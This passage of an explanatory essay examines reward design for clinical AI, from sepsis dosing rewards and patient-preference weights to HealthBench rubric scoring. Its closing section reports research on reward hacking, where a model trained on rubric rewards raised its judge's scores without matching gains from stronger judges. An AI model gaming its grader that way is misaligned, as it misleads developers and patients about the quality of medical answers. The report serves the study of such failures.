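| 3 | Survival with a poor outcome, such as new permanent dialysis or discharge to a hospice |
| 4 | Survival with a reasonable recovery but significant continuing illness |
| 5 | Survival with a good recovery and little lasting damage |

The model also gave each summary a relevance score from 0 to 1 for how informative it was about sepsis treatment. One patient in the paper needed vasopressors briefly, received two stents for heart disease and went home. The model graded this course 4, with a relevance of 0.82. According to its explanation, the patient's only remaining limitations came from chronic heart failure. Better doses of fluid in the first three days might not have raised that grade.

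Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, independently graded 150 summaries using the same definitions. The model's grade matched a clinician's exactly 72% of the time, about as often as two clinicians' grades matched each other (74%), and was within one grade 99% of the time. Ratings of relevance matched less often. The model's rating fell in the same category as a clinician's 49% of the time, compared with 52% between clinicians.

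The model can therefore apply these definitions about as consistently as the clinicians. Part of the task is easy, because a summary normally states whether the patient died, which separates grades 1 and 2 from the rest. The main measure of agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.91, also depends on assumed distances between grades, because it counts a two-grade disagreement as four times as serious as a one-grade disagreement.

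### Pairs, weights and margins

The program pairs courses with different grades and treats the one with the higher grade as preferred. It then learns a reward for each four-hour period from the patient's condition and doses, using a modified Bradley–Terry model. Let y₁ and y₂ be the grades of the better and worse course, η₁ and η₂ their relevance scores, and R₁ and R₂ their learned returns. The loss for the pair, which training tries to reduce, is

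w × ln(1 + exp(m − (R₁ − R₂)))

where

w = (y₁ − y₂) × η₁ × η₂

m = m₀ + α(y₁ − y₂)

If w were 1 and m were 0, this would be the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The weight w makes a pair count more when the grades are further apart and the summaries contain more information about sepsis. Training pushes the better course's reward to exceed the other's by the margin m, which also grows with the difference in grades. A further penalty on large rewards keeps them from growing without limit.

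Suppose m₀ is 0, α is 1 and both summaries have a relevance of 1. If two courses have grades 5 and 4 and their learned returns are 1 point apart, the loss is 0.69. If the grades are 5 and 1 and the returns are still 1 point apart, the loss is 12.2, so training pushes the returns apart much more strongly. If both summaries had a relevance of 0.5, each loss would be a quarter as large.

Before training a dosing policy, Tan and colleagues capped the highest and lowest 1% of the learned rewards for single four-hour periods, then passed each reward through tanh to keep it between −1 and 1. As they note, this preserves the order of the rewards for single periods, but it can change the order of returns, which add up the rewards over a course of treatment. Suppose one course has rewards of 3 and 0 in two periods, and another has 1.2 and 1.2. The first has the higher total, 3 against 2.4. If tanh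 is applied directly to these values, the totals become about 1.0 and 1.7, so the second ranks higher. The policy may therefore maximise a return that ranks some courses differently from the return originally fitted to the grades.

The learned reward nevertheless follows the grades fairly well. In patients the program had not trained on, the rank correlation between a course's average reward and its grade was 0.63. When the researchers shuffled the grades among patients and repeated the training, the reward had almost no relation to how patients fared.

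### Is a death one grade worse than a poor survival?

The five grades form an ordinal scale, but w and m use the differences between them. The steps from grade 1 to grade 2 (sudden death to slow death), from grade 2 to grade 3 (death to survival with a poor outcome), and from grade 4 to grade 5 therefore all get the same weight and margin. The definitions rank the courses but give no reason to think these steps are equally large.

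This example shows what equal steps between grades would imply if the learned returns matched the grades exactly. Suppose a patient will certainly end at grade 4 without a new treatment. The treatment leads either to grade 5 or, with some probability, to death at grade 2. The numberings below all keep the grades in the same order.

| Numbers for grades 1 to 5 | Gain from grade 4 to 5 | Loss from grade 4 to 2 | Highest acceptable risk of death |
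|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1, 2, 100, 101, 102 | 1 | 99 | 1% |

Few doctors would accept a one-in-three risk of death to turn a reasonable recovery into a good one. Nothing in the grades prevents a policy from taking that risk, though the policy of Tan and colleagues may not take it, because training can make the gap between death and survival larger than the margin requires, and the later transformation changes the gaps again. Anyone who thinks death is much worse than the other steps would have to put that into the numbers, as the designers of the chemotherapy trial did with −60.

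Dropping the grade differences from the formula would not settle how far apart the rewards should be, because the program would then use only the order within each pair. The gaps would depend on how consistently the recorded conditions and doses predict the better grade, and on the penalty for large rewards. A more direct remedy would be to ask the three clinicians what risk of a grade 2 death they would accept to move a patient from grade 4 to grade 5. Their answers would give the spacing a basis in medical judgment, though the clinicians might not agree.

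The order of the grades is open to dispute. Grade 2 covers patients who were already very ill, for instance with metastatic cancer, so a death can receive a higher grade because of the patient's earlier health. A hospice patient counts as a survivor at grade 3, but Tan and colleagues evaluated their policies on a separate discharge scale that scores both hospice and death as 0. Yunfan Zhao argues that learning a reward from preferences or language may make it easier to specify but does not remove the normative choice. He adds that designers should not express strict medical prohibitions only as large negative rewards, because a program can violate a prohibition when other rewards outweigh the penalty.

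### Summaries written after the outcome

A doctor who writes a discharge summary already knows how the patient fared, so the summary is useful for describing the result but less reliable for judging earlier decisions. After a death, a decline can look more inevitable than it did at the time, and the difference between grades 1 and 2 depends partly on that impression. A patient can also do badly by chance after a sensible dose.

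The summary covers the whole hospital stay, but the program gets data from at most three days of it. If a patient recovers from sepsis and then has a stroke in the second week, the lower grade also counts against the doses from the first three days. The relevance score is meant to reduce the influence of such cases. It probably helps, because the learned reward matched patients' recovery slightly less well when the researchers left the score out. However, the model has to infer from the text what caused the outcome.

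The pairs also compare different patients. In the chemotherapy experiments by Cheng and colleagues, both courses started from the same simulated patient, so a better result under one dose was evidence for that dose. Here, a patient with mild sepsis who received little drug may be paired with a gravely ill patient who received a lot. The first will usually have the higher grade, so the program could learn to favor low doses. It accounts for recorded measurements such as blood pressure and SOFA score, but this reduces the problem only as far as those measurements capture how ill the patient was.

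### Doctors who happened to agree with the program

Each policy had its own reward, so their returns could not be compared directly. Tan and colleagues instead measured how far the doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations and whether patients fared worse when the difference was larger. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and several measures of severity. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a similar comparison in the earlier work by Raghu and colleagues.

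The table shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more distance from each policy.

| Reward used for the policy | Odds of death in hospital | Days without organ support in the first week | Hours until shock resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | 62% higher | 0.84 fewer | 7.8 more |
| Survival or death only | 65% higher | 0.62 fewer | 5.1 more |
| SOFA and lactate | 65% higher | 0.64 fewer | 5.4 more |
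| NEWS2 | 36% higher | 0.49 fewer | 6.5 more |
| None (random doses) | 1% lower | 0.21 more | 4.2 fewer |

Agreement with the new policy was linked to survival about as strongly as agreement with the policy trained only on survival, and it was linked more strongly to a quick recovery. The researchers repeated the analysis with 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, after retraining the policies on the measurements available there. The differences in recovery were smaller, but agreement with the new policy was still the most strongly linked to days without organ support and time to the end of shock.

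The row for random doses is a reason for caution. Random recommendations contain no medical knowledge, yet patients whose actual doses were further from them left shock about four hours sooner. This is probably because a patient who receives no drugs is further, on average, from a random dose than one who receives medium doses. Patients who need no drugs also tend to be healthier, and the adjustment evidently did not remove this difference in health.

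The same effect could favour the new policy, which recommends minimal treatment for less severely ill patients and only selective use of vasopressors for the others. For a policy that never recommended any drug, the distance would be the dose each patient received. Patients on high doses are usually sicker. Vasopressors also count as organ support, so patients who receive them for longer have fewer days without organ support by definition, and the study counts a patient as in shock until vasopressors stop. A no-drug policy could therefore look good on both measures of recovery. Luo and colleagues recommend testing such a policy as a check, but Tan and colleagues compared their policy only with random doses.

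### What a trial would add

An invented example shows how agreement can mislead. Suppose 5% of mildly ill patients and 40% of severely ill patients die, whatever dose they receive. Doctors give low doses to 900 of 1,000 mild patients and to 100 of 1,000 severe ones. Mortality is then 8.5% among patients on low doses and 36.5% among those on high doses. A policy of low doses for everyone would seem to save many lives, even though the dose has no effect on survival. Researchers can correct for this if the records show who was severely ill, but doctors also respond to signs that nobody writes down.

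Another approach is to give more weight to past patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would. This leaves very few useful cases. If doctors gave the recommended dose half the time, independently in each period, all 18 doses would match in about one course in 262,000. The estimate would then depend on a handful of patients at most. Luo and colleagues found that one such method gave random doses a value of −3.84 under the NEWS2 reward, better than the −4.39 for the doctors' actual treatment. They took this as a sign that the estimates were unreliable.

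Records also contain little evidence about doses that doctors avoid. In Lu and colleagues' study, doctors commonly gave the sickest patients maximum doses of both treatments, while the programs rarely chose those doses. Hardly any of the sickest patients in the data had received what the programs chose, so the estimated value of those choices was largely a guess, and a better reward would not supply the missing cases.

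Tan and colleagues state that their results show associations, not causes, and call for prospective tests before any use with patients. One option is silent deployment, in which a program makes recommendations during real care but doctors don't see them. This can reveal unsafe or impractical advice, but only a trial in which some doctors receive the recommendations can show whether patients do better. The trial would count deaths and days of organ support separately. If the recommendations shortened organ support but caused slightly more deaths, the hospital would have to decide how many fewer days of support would offset one death.

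## Weights taken from patients' own preferences

The numbers in the chemotherapy and sepsis rewards came from researchers, coded rules and doctors' notes. Health economists instead ask people what risk of death they would accept for better health, or how much life they would give up for it. A penalty for death based on their answers would be harder to call arbitrary, because it would follow from choices patients say they would make.

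### Trading illness against death

In the *standard gamble*, a patient chooses between staying in their present state of health for certain and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills them. The interviewer varies the risk of death until the patient finds the two options equally good. Full health counts as 1 and death as 0. If the patient accepts a risk of up to 10%, the treatment at that risk is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the present state is also worth 0.9. The scores in the 2009 trial have a break-even risk of 20%, which would put an unchanged condition at 0.8.

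In the *time trade-off*, which involves no risk, the patient compares ten years in the present state with a shorter time in full health. If eight healthy years seem just as good, then ten years at value v equal eight years at value 1, so v is 0.8. This assumes that the patient would give up the same share of any lifespan, but someone with a year to live may refuse to give up even a month.

*Quality-adjusted life years* are the time spent in each state multiplied by the value of that state, then added together. Two years at 0.9 followed by one at 0.5 make 2.3 quality-adjusted years. In an earlier example, a program that counted only survival time ranked 14 months with constant nausea above 13.5 months without it. If a month with nausea is worth 0.9, the longer course yields only 12.6 quality-adjusted months, so a program that counted those would rank the 13.5 months without nausea higher.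 The longer course is better only for patients who value a month with nausea above 0.96.

Because death is worth 0, the designer needs no separate penalty for it, just as with survival time. A death already lowers the return by the value of the time the patient loses. Some people consider a few states, such as constant extreme pain, worse than death, and these states get negative values. A program that maximised quality-adjusted time would then choose a shorter life in such a state over a longer one.

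### How far the answers disagree

The standard gamble usually gives higher values than the time trade-off when researchers ask the same people both questions. One reason is that many people dislike gambling with their lives, so they accept only a small risk, which raises the value calculated for their present state. Patients also often rate their own condition higher than members of the public who try to imagine it do, perhaps because patients adapt. A designer who wants a single value for a month with severe side effects therefore has to choose which question to ask and whom to ask.

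For states worse than death, the weights depend even more on the researcher's choices. Suppose a person finds dying now as good as living four years in a terrible state followed by six healthy years. If a healthy year is worth 1, death is worth 0, and a year in the terrible state is worth v, then 4v + 6 = 0, so v is −1.5. Researchers usually rescale such answers so that no value falls below −1. For EQ-5D, a widely used questionnaire that describes health in five dimensions, the original British method would turn this answer into −0.6 and the American one into about −0.04. The worst state the questionnaire can describe was valued at −0.594 in Britain and −0.109 in the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the two publics, but some of it comes from the rescaling.

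### The best treatment for every weighting

Patients weigh outcomes differently, even in the many treatment decisions that don't involve death. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, write that there is often no obviously correct reward for clinical trial data, because the right quantity to optimise depends on the people making the decision. Accurate weights are hard to get by asking each patient, and a recommendation based on one set doesn't show whether slightly different weights would have changed it.

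Lizotte and colleagues therefore reverse the order. Their program works out, for each treatment, the range of weights that makes it the best choice. With two outcomes, the reward is

(1 − δ) × first outcome + δ × second outcome

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the second outcome. Lizotte (2011), in *Learning Treatment Policies for Inverse Preference Elicitation*, gives an example with four treatments. The outcomes could be relief from the symptoms of schizophrenia and control of body weight, which many antipsychotic drugs increase.

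| Treatment | Symptom relief | Weight control | Best when δ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | Below 0.43 |
| B | 5 | 6 | Between 0.43 and 0.75 |
| C | 2 | 7 | Above 0.75 |
| D | 3 | 4 | Never |

The patient doesn't need to know δ precisely, only which range it falls in. Lizotte contrasts this with a direct question. Suppose a patient could have 8 points of symptom relief and 5 of weight control. How many points of weight control would make up for having only 5 points of symptom relief? An answer of 9 means δ is 0.43, on the border between A and B. An answer of 8 gives 0.50 and leads to B, while 10 gives 0.375 and leads to A. Few patients could answer that precisely, and Lizotte doubts that such questions work. If the patient is near a border, the two treatments are about equally good, and Lizotte and colleagues suggest choosing by dosing schedule or cost.

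With several stages of treatment, the program works backwards from the last stage, as ordinary Q-learning does, but it keeps a value for every δ. At the last stage, each treatment's value is a straight line in δ, and the highest line at each δ gives the best available value. An earlier treatment's value at each δ is the average of these best values over the states that could follow it. The calculation assumes that the patient's δ is the same at every stage.

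Lizotte's sample decision aid reduces the ranges to a small table for doctors. For a patient with moderate symptoms, it lists olanzapine if the patient strongly prefers symptom relief, olanzapine or ziprasidone if that preference is mild, and ziprasidone if the patient cares more about body weight. *Estimating optimal individualized treatment rules with multistate processes* describes a coarser approach. Researchers get a limited set of preference weights from clinicians or a patient survey and compute a treatment rule for each. The doctor then uses the rule whose weight is closest to the patient's.

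These methods still require a value judgment, but they move it from the design stage to the consultation, where the patient who will live with the side effects can take part in it.

### A weight from yes-or-no questions

In *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (2018), Butler, Laber and colleagues estimate a weight for each patient. *Precision Medicine*, a lecture on the method by Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021), explains that patients can't choose such weights without special training, so the researchers infer them from patients' answers to easy questions.

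The method assumes that each patient has a hidden preference h, and that the patient's utility is

Φ(h) × first outcome + (1 − Φ(h)) × second outcome

Φ(h) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below h, so it is always between 0 and 1. A patient with h = 0 gives both outcomes a weight of 0.5, and a patient with h = 1 gives the first a weight of 0.84. If p is the probability that the patient answers yes to a question, then

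ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁h

Each question has its own β₀ and β₁. For a question with β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 2, 88% of patients with h = 1 would answer yes, compared with 12% of those with h = −1. The program estimates these coefficients from everyone's answers, then estimates each patient's h. Separate models predict both outcomes under each treatment, and the program recommends the treatment with the higher expected utility.

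The answers show which patients lean further towards efficacy, but they don't determine the weights on their own. Doubling every h and halving every β₁ leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, yet it raises the weight of a patient with h = 1 from 0.84 to 0.98. The designer therefore has to assume how h is distributed among patients. If the distribution is standard normal, the weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each patient's exchange rate between outcomes is set by their rank among patients, so one who leans towards efficacy more than 84% of the others gets a weight of 0.84.

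Butler and colleagues applied the method to the first phase of CATIE, a trial that randomly assigned patients with schizophrenia to one of five drugs. They compared perphenazine, the one older drug, with the four newer ones as a group. The outcomes were a symptom score and a count of side effects, and the preferences came from nine yes-or-no questions about attitudes to medication. Recommendations based on symptoms alone tended to favour the newer drugs, those based on side effects alone favoured perphenazine, and those based on both fell in between. This shows that the weights influence the choice of drug, but not that patients would be happier with the drugs the method recommended.

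If there is no good questionnaire, researchers can try to infer patients' weights from what their doctors prescribed, as *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* (2017) proposes. The method assumes that doctors try to serve each patient's preferences and sometimes fail. In one of the paper's simulations, with 100 patients and one outcome three times as important as the other, the best possible treatment rule scored 1.90. The learned rule scored 1.88 if doctors chose correctly 80% of the time. If they did so only 60% of the time, it scored 1.75, slightly below the 1.77 for a rule that ignored the less important outcome. With real patients, the method also can't separate what patients want from what their doctors think they should want.

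### Several stages and more than two treatments

Butler and colleagues' method covers one decision between two treatments. Butler (2016) had already extended it to several stages in *Using Patient Preferences to Estimate Optimal Treatment Strategies for Competing Outcomes*. In *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, Zhong and Wang (2026) also allow more than two treatments per stage and questions with more than two answers.

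Their utility has the same form, with efficacy as the first outcome and toxicity as the second, scored so that higher values are better. The program maximises the sum of the utilities over all stages. Patients fill in a questionnaire at each stage, so their weights can change. For a question with answers a, b and c, the model relates h to the log odds of choosing b over a and of choosing c over a. The program starts with an initial estimate of each patient's h, uses it to estimate the questions' coefficients, then uses those coefficients to improve the estimates of h. It repeats these steps until the estimates converge.

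It then builds a decision tree, which divides patients into groups by characteristics such as age or test results and assigns one treatment to each group. Nobody knows which treatment would have been best for a past patient, so APP-RL can't learn from correct labels as an ordinary classification tree does. Instead, it estimates the average utility that each group would have under each treatment. It combines a model of the outcomes with a model of who received which treatment, and with enough data the estimate is right if either model is correct. To build the tree, it tries different ways of splitting a group in two and keeps the split with the highest estimated utility. It stops when the groups would become too small, the improvement falls below a threshold, or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

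The program begins with the last stage. For an earlier stage, it takes each patient's actual later results and adds the estimated benefit the patient would have gained from the best later treatments.

Zhong and Wang tested the method only on simulated patients, each of whom answered ten questions per stage. The table shows how often the method found the correct treatment, or both correct treatments in the two-stage tests, averaged over 200 repetitions. When they tried several variants of a test, the table includes only one.

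| Test | 300 patients | 500 patients | 1,000 patients | 2,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, two treatments | 87.1% | 92.7% | 96.6% | – |
| The same, with Butler and colleagues' method | 70.6% | 73.8% | 77.3% | – |
| One stage, three treatments | 85.3% | 92.7% | 97.5% | – |
| Two stages, three treatments each, correct rule is a tree | – | – | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Two stages, three treatments each, correct rule is not a tree | – | – | 81.6% | 82.3% |

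Choosing at random would find both correct treatments in the two-stage tests about 11% of the time. APP-RL's large lead over Butler and colleagues' method comes from a test that suits APP-RL, because the correct rule was itself a tree. Zhong and Wang claim the advantage only for such cases.

In the one-stage tests, the correct treatment doesn't depend on what the patient prefers. With two treatments, everyone whose first characteristic is above −0.25 and whose second is at most 0.5 should get one treatment, and everyone else the other. To ensure this, the simulator adjusts the effects on efficacy and toxicity to each patient's preference, so that the correct treatment is always worth exactly 1 point more. A real drug's side effects don't depend on what the patient prefers. High accuracy therefore shows that the program can find a rule based on patients' characteristics when it has to estimate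 each patient's weights, but not that patients who want different things would get different treatments.

The tree is unlikely to match the first treatment to each patient's preferences, because it splits patients by their characteristics and not by their answers about what they prefer. Two patients with the same characteristics but opposite preferences would get the same first treatment. Preferences can influence the second treatment, because the tree can use the utility the patient got from the first.

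Zhong and Wang acknowledge that their utility covers only two outcomes and that the questionnaires and calculations take a lot of work and time. They would like a future version to offer a set of treatments instead of a single recommendation, with no treatment in the set worse than another on every outcome. This would bring the method closer to Lizotte's.

In *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023) use each patient's estimated weights directly to choose a treatment, and they allow more than two outcomes. They simulated a two-stage trial for chronic back pain in which patients answer 12 either-or questions, rank three outcomes and later rate their satisfaction with the treatment. Because the satisfaction ratings depend on results the patient has experienced, they can help determine the weights themselves, not just the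 patient's rank.

Knowing the weights helped only a little. With 300 patients, the method improved average utility by 0.155 compared with the trial's own treatments, while a rule that weighted all three outcomes equally improved it by 0.148. Even a program given every patient's true weights improved it by only 0.169. In a case like this, most of the benefit comes from predicting the outcomes well, and a designer who can't measure preferences loses little by using equal weights. The loss could be much larger where patients' weights differ more or the treatments have more opposed effects.

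### When the exchange rate isn't constant

All of these methods multiply each outcome by a weight and add the results, so the rate at which a patient would trade one outcome for another stays the same however good or bad the outcomes are. A fall in pain from 9 to 7 on a ten-point scale counts as much as a fall from 2 to 0, although the first may allow a patient to sleep. Kosorok and colleagues concede that a constant rate may be unreasonable in some settings.

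Butler and colleagues partly answer this objection by proving that, with two treatments, the best rule for any reasonable utility is also the best rule for some weighted sum of the two outcomes. If one treatment is better on both outcomes, every weight leads to it. If each is better on one outcome, some weights lead to one treatment and some to the other, so at least one weight gives the right choice. That weight may have to differ between patients with different characteristics, and the proof doesn't guarantee that a questionnaire will find it.

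The reply fails with three treatments. Suppose a new treatment replaces B in Lizotte's example and gives 4.5 points on both outcomes. Neither A nor C is better on both, and a patient who wants to avoid a very poor result on either outcome might well choose the new treatment. Yet for every δ, A or C has a higher weighted sum. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) states more generally that some undominated policies are not optimal for any such weighting.

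*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) recommends keeping the weighted sum and changing what goes into it. Severe pain, for example, could be a separate outcome with its own weight. Butler's dissertation replaces the straight line with a flexible curve that never falls as an outcome improves. Both remedies require more information from patients, and Lizotte and colleagues warn that non-linear preferences are much harder to compute with and interpret when there are several stages.

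### Preferences that change during treatment

Zhong and Wang give the example of a student with epilepsy who accepts a higher risk of seizures, and gives up driving, to think more clearly at university. After moving to the suburbs, the student needs to drive and makes the opposite choice. Lizotte's fixed δ can't represent this change within a single plan, though a doctor could look up a different range at the next visit. APP-RL can use the new weight. In its two-stage test, the result of the first treatment influenced the patient's later preference.

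This flexibility creates a problem when treatment changes what the patient wants. Suppose a drug gives 8 points of efficacy and 2 of tolerability at the second stage. With equal weights, this result is worth 5 points. If the first treatment has led the patient to put 90% of the weight on efficacy, the same result is worth 7.4. A program that adds up utilities under changing weights could therefore choose a first treatment because it makes the patient care less about side effects. Some patients do adapt in this way and are glad of it, but others would object to a program that chose treatments to bring about this change.

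Zitovsky and colleagues recommend questionnaires that measure stable, long-term trade-offs rather than passing satisfaction with a treatment, which makes the weights steadier. However, a patient may not know how bad a side effect is until they have had it, in which case their later answer is better informed.

### Disagreement hidden in an average

In an earlier example, one patient would accept a 2% risk of death for a cure and another would accept 20%. Under the standard gamble, their present states are worth 0.98 and 0.80. The average, 0.89, implies a break-even risk of 11%, which is more than five times what the cautious patient would accept and about half of what the other would accept. A doctor treating one patient does not need a single value for everybody, although a health service deciding which drugs to pay for does.

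The same thing can happen within a single group of a decision tree. Suppose 60 patients give efficacy a weight of 0.8 and 40 others with the same characteristics give it 0.2, with the remaining weight on tolerability. One drug scores 10 on efficacy and 2 on tolerability, and another scores 4 and 7. Averaged over all 100 patients, the first drug's weighted score is 6.5 and the second's is 5.3, so the tree assigns the first drug to everyone. But for the 40 patients who care more about side effects, the first drug scores only 3.6 and the second 6.4. Lizotte's method would show that the first drug is best for anyone whose weight on efficacy is above 0.45 and the second for anyone below it, so both groups could get the drug they prefer.

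## Points for medical answers by language models

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT for health questions in early 2026. Developers who want to compare or improve answers to such questions rarely learn what happened to the people who asked, so they can't score an answer by survival time or tumour size. Instead, they use points that physicians assign to the answer's contents.

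### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical answers, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations in which a patient or health professional asks a language model for help. Each has its own *rubric*, a list of criteria with points attached. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar Chinese test, reports 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation.

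A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults such as harmful advice. Another language model, GPT-4.1, decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. The score is then

(points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available)

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, tested their own company's medical assistant and published some of the rubrics. One question is about a haemophilia patient with a bleeding joint, whose blood pressure keeps falling despite clotting factor treatment. The table compares the assistant's answer with two hypothetical ones.

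| Criterion | Points | Assistant's answer | Same answer with a dose | Only a call for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 25 available | −3 | 5 | 10 |
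| Score | | −12% | 20% | 40% |

Leaving out the call for help lowers an answer's score by 20 points, because the answer misses the 10-point reward and also incurs the penalty. With these four criteria, an answer containing only the call for help therefore ranks above one containing everything else. But if the rubric also gave 3 points each for advice on monitoring and on resting the joint, these two minor criteria would reverse the ranking, even with the points for the emergency unchanged. The answer with everything except the call for help would earn 11 of 31 points, and the call for help alone would earn 10.

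A shorter rubric can be even more forgiving. In another example, a tuberculosis patient's oxygen level is falling, and the assistant again doesn't recommend emergency help. The answer misses 5 points for this but earns 5 for relevance, so it scores 50%.

How two answers compare also depends on how negative scores are treated. Ravichandran and colleagues raise every negative score to zero, so their assistant's answer on haemophilia would score the same as a blank answer. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official procedure applies the limit of zero only to the average over all conversations. Under that rule, the assistant's answer scores −12% and a blank answer −40%.

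### An exchange rate for every question

The 2009 chemotherapy trial used one set of eight scores for all patients, whereas HealthBench has thousands of rubrics, each for one conversation. Experts have much the same task in both, which is to decide how much good offsets a serious failure. In the 2009 table, four cures offset one death. In the haemophilia rubric, about three merits, each worth as much as mentioning fluids, offset a missing call for help. *GAPS* (2025), which presents another medical benchmark, objects that people weight HealthBench's criteria "without a transparent rationale". In *PanCanBench* (2026), which tests answers about pancreatic cancer, rubric designers are instructed to give each item up to 10 points according to its clinical and informational importance. Two designers could follow that rule and still disagree about how many useful facts make up for a dangerous error.

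HealthBench's points are easier to check than the −60. A doctor can read the rubric for a single question, object to one entry and propose another number. The doctor can also see whether an answer mentions fluids, while the effect of the −60 emerged only from months of simulated treatment. But the points score an answer's text rather than its consequences, so they don't show what risk of death a physician would accept.

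Some trade-offs in the overall score come from the arithmetic rather than from any physician's choice. Every conversation has the same weight in the average, so a point on a 10-point rubric counts two and a half times as much as a point on a 25-point rubric. A perfect score for a note about slightly raised blood pressure therefore offsets a zero in an emergency.

### Where physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians agree with one another 55 to 75% of the time on whether an answer meets HealthBench's criteria, and that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often. GPT-4.1's macro F1, which gives equal weight to its accuracy on met and unmet criteria, is 0.709 out of a possible 1.

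Borgohain and Mariathas also analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case combined a conversation, an answer and a criterion, and usually two physicians judged it. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The rate was 25.8% for emergency referrals, where one verdict can greatly affect the score. In the haemophilia example, a different verdict on the 10-point criterion changes the score by 40 percentage points.

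Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts depends on the particular case or on chance. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they are, account for only 2.4% of it, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a question lacked context or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. Clearer questions might therefore help, although missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

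All these figures concern whether an answer meets a criterion. Physicians who agree that an answer omits the call for help could still disagree about whether to subtract 10 points or 30.

The best argument for rubrics is that narrow questions are easier to answer consistently than broad ones. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two actors separately played the patient in each of ten scenarios, and researchers compared the rankings of doctors and AI systems from the two sets of conversations. The rankings by total rubric score agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.915, but some broader ratings, such as how clearly the doctor explained things, were unreliable. Broad ratings were also unreliable in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), where three experts rated answers about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in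 their ratings reflected real differences between the answers, and the experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items.

Individual criteria also tend to be medically sound, even when a language model writes them. For *ConRub-Med* (2026), two medical experts judged whether rewarding each of 272 such criteria would be correct and safe, and they disagreed about only two.

### Rubrics as training rewards

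Once a model can grade answers, developers can use the grades as rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer and labelled every criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. Training made higher-graded answers more likely.

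The researchers tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In one, the judge checked each criterion separately and the program added up fixed weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

A dosing question from their data shows the risk of adding up weights. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents for a full correction, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The formula and the safe dose each have a weight of 1.0. An answer that recommends all 780 could still earn 1.0 for the formula, 0.7 for using the patient's data and, from a lenient judge, 0.7 for showing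 the calculation. Its total would be 2.4 of the 5.3 points available, or 45%.

To compare rubrics with overall ratings, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
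| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

In the three rubric rows, the judge read the criteria and then gave a single rating, so the improvement did not come from adding up points. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed sums easier to interpret but potentially brittle. The importance labels seem to have mattered little, since a version without them scored 38.8% and the full rubrics scored 37.2%.

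The researchers also argue that rewards learned from people's comparisons, the kind usually used to train language models, reflect superficial features such as length and require many comparisons. They didn't train a model on such a reward, so their results don't show which approach is better.

HealthBench consists of rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the final test. A model that had learned what GPT-4o-mini grades highly would therefore have scored well, even without giving better medical answers. The science version of the experiment offers some independent evidence, because training on rubrics also improved multiple-choice results by up to 7% relative to training on overall ratings.

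### Higher scores for worse answers

Several of the same researchers later tested whether higher rubric scores meant better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 12,500 medical questions and used three stronger models to judge the results. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward kept rising, but scores from the stronger judges improved much less. Early in training, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly counted as met, and this rose to 65% by the end. A common error by GPT-4o-mini was counting a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part.

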